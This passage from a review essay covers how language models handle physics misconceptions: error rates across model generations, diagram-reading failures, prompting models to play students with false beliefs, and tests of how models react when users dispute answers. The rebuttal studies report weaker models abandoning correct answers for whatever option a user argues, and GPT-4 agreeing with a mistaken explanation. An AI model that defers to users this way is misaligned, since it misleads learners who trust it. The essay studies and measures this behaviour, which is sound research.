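Reid and Galloway offer the cleanest comparison because they gave both models the same test. The share of wrong answers fell from 31% to 14%. Their presentation doesn't state the reasoning setting, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from new training and how much from longer reasoning. They also rewrote five text-only questions with new scenarios. The originals include the steel ball thrown upwards and the tennis ball, so they are well suited to tracking the impetus belief, but the slides compare scores and the chatbot's stated confidence without sorting the wrong answers by misconception. ChatGPT sometimes stated 99% confidence on questions it never got right.

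Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, tested GPT-5.1 on screenshots of 20 FCI questions and allowed it to reply only with a letter. It was right every time on 11 questions and never right on three, which account for 300 of its 475 errors. On two of those three, it chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts.

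Deutsch and Oca recorded how the answers spread over the options but did not match the options to misconceptions. They also showed 38 engineering students GPT-5.1's solution to a question on which it usually gave the same wrong answer, and 36 rejected the solution. For a similar error about electricity and magnetism, 34 rejected it. If the errors had matched a common misconception among the students, more of them should have accepted the solutions. But the students had already taken a relevant course, and two questions are too few to characterise all of the model's errors.

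The same study shows why the effects of a newer model generation and of added reasoning need to be tested separately. GPT-5.1 scored 57% on 26 questions from the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism. GPT-4o, a model more than a year older, had scored 54% on the full English version in Kortemeyer and colleagues' survey. But Kortemeyer and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before choosing, while GPT-5.1 had to answer with a single letter. The newer model might have shown a larger gain under the same conditions.

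### University problems over five generations

GPT-5.1 did much better on electromagnetism when it had room to write a full solution. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) gave successive models university exam problems and marked their solutions by hand. Their first study used 30 problems and covered three generations of models, released between mid-2024 and January 2025.

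| Generation | Model | Classical mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 56% |
| 1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85% | 88% | 75% |
| 2 | o1 | 90% | 95% | 78% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 98% | 76% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 99% | 89% |
| 3 | o3-mini | 99% | 99% | 91% |

A second study added two generations of models and used 18 of the same problems. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored about 97% or 98% on electromagnetism.

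Some of the early improvement did not require a model built specifically to reason. OpenAI designed o1 and o3-mini to reason at length before answering, but DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, nearly matched o3-mini. All of the models had instructions to work step by step, so the comparison does not show how they would have done without written reasoning.

Scores in electromagnetism lagged partly because of one circuit-diagram problem worth 11 of the subject's 88 marks. Models from the first two generations earned only 12% to 15% of the marks on it because they put resistors on the wrong branches. Without that problem, o1's score would rise from 78% to about 87%, close to its score in mechanics. In another problem, most models calculated correctly but got the direction of a current wrong at the end. Neither mistake resembles a popular belief about electricity.

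Donaldson and colleagues attribute other mistakes to common textbook forms. One problem required the inverse Lorentz transformation, which converts a position and time measured by a moving observer into those measured by an observer at rest. For motion along one line, the position is

x = γ(x′ + vt′)

where *v* is the moving observer's speed, *x′* and *t′* are that observer's measurements, and *γ* is a factor that depends on the speed. The more familiar formula converts in the other direction and has a minus sign. Early models used the familiar one. If the observer travels at 60% of the speed of light, *γ* is 1.25, and an event at the observer's own position after four years lies 3 light-years ahead of the starting point. With the wrong sign, it lies 3 light-years behind.

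A mechanics problem from their set of picture questions produced a similar error. The drawing showed a horizontal force pushing an object on a slope, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, as it is in many textbook exercises. This is the wrong-template error described earlier. On a 30-degree slope, a horizontal push of 20 newtons contributes only about 17 newtons along the slope, and the other component, 10 newtons, presses the object into the surface. The error became less common as the models got better at using the picture. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro lost few marks in mechanics, and the researchers credit them with reading such drawings more accurately.

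Other exam results show the same fall in the number of errors. According to Europhysics News (2026), GPT-3.5 answered 23% of a set of university textbook questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 94%. On questions for 16-year-olds, the scores were 81% and 99%. However, these exam scores do not reveal misconceptions.

Even a reasoning model can make most of its errors on problems with pictures. Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, had OpenAI's o4-mini solve 1,203 textbook problems five times each. It scored 96% on text-only problems and 79% on those with pictures. About a third of the problems had pictures, so these scores imply that nearly three-quarters of the errors were on those problems. In the chapter on motion along a straight line, the model scored 100% on text-only problems and 46% on those with pictures. Bralin and Rebello did not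 test a comparable model without reasoning, so their results do not show how many errors the reasoning prevented.

These studies suggest that newer models make fewer conceptual errors and that misread pictures account for a large share of the remaining errors. This is less certain for the newest models, because few inventory results seem to exist for models released in 2026. The main one is Tufino and colleagues' rerun of the CRCI, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on one question and did worse on another. A larger or more expensive model does not always do better within one generation, since Gemini 3 Flash outscored Gemini 3 Pro on the same test.

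### How could one follow a single misconception?

No published study appears to follow one physics misconception across the sizes of a single model family. Liu and colleagues had suitable models, but they pooled many subjects and did not label the wrong answers by the misconception they reflected. Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, compared 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 102 inventory questions with images. But those models differ in much more than size, and the images add errors unrelated to beliefs about motion.

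A study of the impetus belief could use the Qwen models that Liu and colleagues tested. It should use new, text-only questions, each with one option that expresses the belief, and include unfamiliar settings as well as thrown balls and sliding pucks. If the larger models stopped giving impetus answers only for the balls and pucks, they would probably have learned the standard examples rather than the general principle.

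The smallest models might fail because they don't understand the questions. To check this, the researcher could add questions where impetus theory and Newtonian mechanics agree, such as the one about a stone released from rest. A model that gets these wrong isn't following either theory. The researcher should also test each model before and after chatbot training, and with and without written reasoning, because otherwise the effects of training or reasoning could be mistaken for an effect of size.

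The study would also need many questions. A model that is wrong 5% of the time would make only one or two errors on a test as long as the FCI. Collecting 100 errors would take about 2,000 questions, and if a third of those errors reflected the impetus belief, the margin of error would still be about nine percentage points. Asking the same 30 questions repeatedly would not help, because the errors might all come from two or three of them. Recording the probability that each model gives to the impetus option on every question, including those it answers correctly, would be more efficient. If that probability fell steadily with size in all settings, the belief would be weakening. If it fell no faster than the probability of the other wrong options, the larger models would be making fewer errors, but of the same kind.

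## How do wording and role instructions change the errors?

The errors described so far came from questions that asked for the right answer, but researchers have also asked models to make the mistakes a student would make. A model that gives the impetus answer on request can reproduce the misconception, but this is no evidence that it would make the same mistake when asked for the right answer. Role-play can still test whether a model can infer what a false belief implies in a new situation and keep its answers consistent with that belief.

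### GPT-4 as a novice

In 2023, West wanted to know whether teachers could use ChatGPT to preview how beginners think. He told it to answer like a high-school student who had never taken physics and had no grasp of Newton's laws, and to give its best guess. He found this wording by trial and error on two FCI questions, one about a truck hitting a car and one about a woman pushing a box. ChatGPT kept giving the expert answer to the truck question until he reminded it of the role both before and after the question.

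West compared the results with his own students' answers from before the course. On 13 of the 23 questions he used, the students' most common answer was wrong. GPT-3.5 gave the same wrong answer on four of these, a less common wrong answer on six and the correct answer on three. It therefore matched the students on four of its ten errors. Picking at random among the wrong options would produce at least four matches more than a fifth of the time, so this is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 could imitate the students.

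West also scored each answer on these questions by the share of students who had chosen it, on a scale where always picking the students' most common answer earns 100. GPT-3.5 scored 63, while random guessing would score 58. GPT-4 scored only 36, because it kept giving correct answers that few beginners choose. He tried several other prompts without success.

The explanations were not much like a beginner's either. GPT-3.5 often cited Newton's laws by name, although the prompt had told it to answer as someone who didn't understand them. GPT-4 mostly avoided the technical terms but presented the Newtonian answer as common sense. For an object moving at constant velocity, it wrote that the upward and downward pulls must be equal because "it makes sense" for them to balance. West compares both models to a professor who can barely remember not knowing the physics.

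He suspects that the training text is responsible. Most people who write about physics problems get the physics right, and some students misuse Newton's laws when they write about them. Hardly anyone writes that they have never heard of Newton's laws and then reasons without them.

### Naming the misconception

A few months later, Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023), in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, had more success getting GPT-4 to give wrong answers. They wanted artificial test results that could help developers try out a new concept inventory before giving it to real students. They gave GPT-4 all 30 FCI questions and described the necessary pictures in words.

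Their first attempt failed in the same way as West's. GPT-4 averaged 24.9 correct answers with no role, and 24.3 when told to answer as either a tenth-grade student or an engineering student. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to answer "from the perspective of a person who has the preconception that", followed by a short description of one misconception. If the misconception had an established name, they used that instead, as in "the impetus preconception". They had first checked that GPT-4 could explain each one. They collected at least seven sets of answers per misconception. Scores fell considerably for almost all the misconceptions, sometimes below the level of guessing.

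When asked about the ball on a string, GPT-4 in the impetus role chose the path that continues around the circle and explained that the impetus keeps driving the ball that way until it is used up. In the role of someone who believes in an outward centrifugal force, it chose a path that first heads outwards. Both times it described what such a person might choose, but it also called the belief a misconception and gave the straight tangent as the correct answer, which a student who held the belief would not do.

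The difference between West's result and this one probably comes from the instructions. "Novice" implies that the student lacks knowledge but doesn't specify what the student believes instead. "The impetus preconception" names the belief, and physics educators have published many descriptions of it, some of which identify the matching FCI option. GPT-4 may therefore have drawn on this literature as much as it simulated a student. A change in the model between the two studies can't fully explain the difference, because Kieser and colleagues found the same contrast between general and specific roles within their own study.

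### Did the belief affect the right questions?

In the role of a person who believes that the stronger party in a collision exerts the larger force, GPT-4 failed nearly every question on the FCI, where guessing would have earned about six correct answers. A person with only that misconception should miss the four questions on Newton's third law and perhaps a few others about competing forces, but would have no reason to misjudge the path of a ball after its string breaks. GPT-4 seems to have treated the description of one misconception as an instruction to be wrong about mechanics in general.

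With the centrifugal role, by contrast, scores were about as high as with no role. This is closer to what the belief implies, because only four questions in the researchers' version offer an outward force or path as an answer. Someone who held the belief consistently but knew the rest of mechanics would lose only about four points.

Kieser and colleagues report that GPT-4's simulated scores were spread about as widely as those of 121 first-year engineering students in Germany. But different sets of errors can produce the same spread of scores. To show that GPT-4 could stand in for students, they would have had to compare which wrong options each group chose.

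The students' reported average of 14% is also puzzling. It is well below the 20% expected from guessing and about half of what Arizona high-school students scored before instruction in 1992. Strong misconceptions can push a score below chance, but engineering students who had covered mechanics at school should do better than this. Unanswered questions or a mistake in the data could explain the figure, so even the match with real students' scores is doubtful.

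### Can a model apply a false rule to a new question?

Other researchers have trained models to make particular mistakes, nearly always in mathematics, where a false rule usually leads to a definite wrong answer. *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024) started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The researchers first trained it on 2,000 correct solutions for each of 15 types of algebra problem, aiming for at least 90% accuracy. They then trained separate copies, each on 100 to 3,200 examples of a single misconception. Because the model could already solve all 15 types, they could check whether learning one mistake also spoiled other answers. They report that the training affected the models' problem-solving more broadly.

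*Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024) describes the same difficulty as a trade-off between simulating students' misconceptions and keeping the model factually accurate. It proposes "hallucination tokens" as one possible remedy. GPT-4 failed almost completely in the collision role, which suggests that prompting can also make a model less accurate.

Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, developed a method called MISTAKE that needs no examples of real students' errors. Suppose the question asks for the range of the numbers 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The range is the largest number minus the smallest, so the correct answer is 27. The method works as follows:

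1. A model proposes three wrong answers, such as 2, 12 and 17.
2. For each one, a model infers a misconception that would lead to it. For 17, this might be the belief that the range is simply the largest number.
3. Another model receives the misconception and the question with all four answers as options, but no hint about which answer the misconception came from. It works out what a student with that misconception would choose.
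4. If the result is 17 again, the misconception explains the answer, and the example receives extra weight in training. If the result is a different wrong answer, the example stays in with normal weight. If it is the correct answer, the program discards the example.
5. The researchers train one model to simulate students and another to infer misconceptions, use both to generate new examples, and repeat the process.

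The extra weight favours precise descriptions over vague ones. "Does not subtract the smallest number from the largest" is true of a student who answers 2, but it also fits many other answers. A model given this description might subtract the last number from the first and get 12.

Ross and Andreas tested the method on school mathematics questions that they had kept out of training. Teachers had written the wrong options and labelled many of them with the underlying misconception. A model received a question and a misconception and had to choose the option that matched the misconception.

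| Model | Solves the question correctly | Chooses the wrong answer that the misconception predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), before MISTAKE | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| The same model after MISTAKE | – | 44.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

A model that avoided the correct answer but ignored the misconception would choose the wrong answer matching that misconception about a third of the time. The smaller models did only slightly better than that. GPT-4.1 did much better and could often apply a described misconception to a question for which it had no worked example of the error.

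This is the closest available test of whether a model can be coherent on request, but it is not a strict one. The dataset has 2,587 different misconceptions and 4,338 labelled wrong answers, so a typical misconception appears only once or twice. Coherence requires a model to apply the same false rule to several questions in a row. If GPT-4.1 succeeded on each with a probability of 66.3% and the results were independent, it would make all three predicted mistakes on a set of three questions only

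0.663³ ≈ 29%

of the time. If it understood some misconceptions perfectly and others not at all, it would manage this about 66% of the time. The published averages can't distinguish the two cases.

A physics version would have to deal with vaguer beliefs. "The range is the largest number" leads to one answer, but two people who believe "the force of the throw gradually runs out" could draw different paths, because the belief leaves open how quickly the force runs out and whether the ball then drops straight down. The instructions would need to be specific enough to predict a particular distractor. Control questions with the same answer under the misconception and correct physics would help identify a model that was getting everything wrong.

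### Does a simulated student keep the misconception?

A student who holds a misconception should be hard to talk out of it, at least with an argument that doesn't address it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether simulated students behave this way. Seven open models were told to play a student who had answered a mathematics question wrongly, and then to respond to a teacher.

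In one of their examples, a student who calculates 182 − 125 gets 63 instead of 57, because he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The teacher might explain borrowing, which addresses the mistake. She might instead address some other misconception, or say only that the answer is wrong. Do and colleagues argue that a faithful simulation should switch to the correct answer mainly in the first case. They measure this with the score

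S = F₁ − ½(F₂ + F₃)

where F₁ is the share of responses that switch to the correct answer after relevant feedback, F₂ the share after feedback about a different misconception, and F₃ the share after the teacher says only that the answer is wrong. The table shows results for arithmetic problems.

| Model | Relevant feedback | Feedback on another misconception | "That's wrong" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
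| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |

The models switched almost as often when the teacher's explanation was unrelated to the mistake. Apparently, any correction prompted them to solve the problem properly. Telling them to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference.

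The test was hard partly because the prompt gave the models the student's wrong answer without the misconception behind it. A model that couldn't infer why the student had written 63 couldn't identify the relevant feedback. The researchers also defined the ideal themselves. A human class would probably not score 1 either, because a real student who hears only that his answer is wrong may check his work and find the error.

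Further training raised the score by up to 0.56. The researchers trained the models on sample replies, written by GPT-4o-mini, in which the student accepted relevant feedback and responded to other feedback by keeping his answer, pushing back or expressing confusion. This taught the models when to accept feedback. It is less clear that they learned a stable false rule, because the score counts only switches to the correct answer, not how the student answers a second problem.

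### What happens when a user disputes the answer?

A user can also push a model towards an error without asking for role-play. In the toy-truck conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a mistaken explanation that the father had suggested. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn, 2026) studied such agreement systematically with two physics questions and eight OpenAI models, or 17 versions if each reasoning setting is counted separately.

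The researchers first asked each version both questions 40 times. They then started new conversations whose history already contained an answer they had written and attributed to the model. The user disputed that answer and argued for another option. They tried every pair of options in both directions, ten times each.

A model that switches from answer A to answer B when the user argues for B may have recognised a better answer, so the researchers also test the reverse. If the model also switches from B to A when the user argues for A, it is following the user. Their sycophancy index takes the lower of the two switching rates for each pair of answers and averages these over all pairs. A stubbornness index does the same with the rates at which the model keeps the answer already in the conversation history.

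One question was a new version of the FCI problem about the ball on a string, with a picture and five paths to choose from.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after the dispute | Sycophancy | Stubbornness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano, high reasoning | 32.5% | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| o3 | 45% | 45% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 37.5% | 22.5% | 0 | 0.76 |
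| GPT-5, high reasoning | 77.5% | 79.5% | 0.06 | 0.05 or less |

GPT-4.1 mini chose the same wrong path in all 40 of its first answers but dropped it whenever the user preferred another, so the usual measures would have overstated how firm the error was. It followed the user to each of the five paths equally often, whether the path was one that many students choose or one that hardly any would.

GPT-5 with high reasoning mostly judged the options on their merits, accepting all of the user's correct suggestions and 13% of the incorrect ones. With minimal reasoning, it usually kept whatever answer the researchers had put into its history, and it accepted only 15% of correct suggestions. Its resistance to suggestions therefore didn't reflect a belief of its own. Nearly all the models wrote that the ball would leave along a tangent, and many then chose the wrong path in the picture, as GPT-4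 and GPT-4o had done with the original question.

The other question is better suited to testing whether models drift towards a beginner's answer. Someone releases a basketball on a wooden ramp one metre high, and the model has to choose its speed at the bottom. An object that slides without friction reaches

v = √(2gh) ≈ 4.4 metres per second

while a rolling ball is slower, because some of the energy goes into its rotation. A solid ball would reach 3.7 metres per second, and a hollow one, which is more like a basketball, 3.4. Dunlap and colleagues regard sliding as the beginner's answer, though they did not test any students.

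GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning gave the sliding answer in all 40 first attempts. After a dispute, it never gave that answer in 60 attempts, even though either the earlier answer or the user had supported sliding in 40 of them. Once rolling came up in the conversation, the model used it. Under pressure, GPT-4.1 distinguished rolling from sliding more reliably than it distinguished the solid ball from the hollow one. It always switched between the two balls when the user suggested it, in both directions, but it never switched from the solid ball to sliding and switched from the hollow ball to sliding only 30% of the time.

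In these results, the weaker models mostly switch to whichever answer the user proposes, and the stronger models switch mainly to better answers. Neither pattern suggests that models switch more readily to an error because it is common among people. With only two questions, ten conversations per direction and no significance tests, the study can't rule out a small effect. A researcher could test for one by having the user argue equally well for two wrong options, one popular with students and one not, and comparing how often the model accepts each.

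### Rewording a single problem

An earlier study of the ramp problem, *Descending an inclined plane with a large language model* (Dunlap, Sissons and Widenhorn, 2025), varied the wording without adding a dispute. GPT-4 was given many versions with different objects, verbs and descriptions of the ramp. The problem was deliberately sparse, so GPT-4 had to determine whether the object rolled or slid.

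Individual keywords affected this decision, and the researchers found that technical terms may influence models and students differently. A physicist reads "no-slip" as an instruction to include rotation, while a beginner may not know the term. Even when GPT-4 got the right answer, it generally didn't state its assumptions.

Some of the combinations were physically impossible, according to *Analyzing the responses of GPT-4 to permutations of a standard mechanics problem* (2024), a conference abstract from the same project. GPT-4 generally did not point out these conflicts, which suggests that it reacted to some of the words without forming a consistent picture of the scene. One version of a problem is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned, as with the word "comoving" on the CRCI.

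Everyday details can have a similar effect. In *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT* (2023), Polverini and Gregorcic report that the chatbot made zoological remarks when asked a physics question about a snail. Its answers were less focused on the physics when the prompt contained superfluous information. They found that telling the chatbot to treat a question as physics could make its answers more correct and more technical. People get this context from sitting in a physics class, but a model may need the prompt to state it.

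Both studies show that wording matters, but neither measures how it affects any single misconception. To test the impetus belief, a researcher could ask a model about the same sliding stone in textbook language, in casual language, and in casual language that includes the user's wrong guess. If impetus answers appeared only with the guess, agreement with the user would explain them. If they appeared in both casual versions, the model might be associating casual language with everyday beliefs. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison.

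No one seems to have tested a simple warning either, such as telling a model that many people wrongly believe a thrown object carries the force of the throw. The heat study comes closest. Its chatbots took a test, received texts correcting common misconceptions, and then took a second test, but there was no comparison group. *PhysicsMind* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pictures of mechanical situations, includes prompts that direct a model to physical principles. Two such prompts raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about Newton's first law to about 65%, mainly because it got better at judging whether objects were stable. GPT-5 reached 77.5% when asked for a direct answer, and its results depended less on the prompt.

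A warning could also make a model overcautious. A rocket with its engine running does have a force acting on it in its direction of motion, and so does a sledge that someone is pulling. A test of the warning should include such cases, because a model that had learned to reject every forward force would get them wrong.
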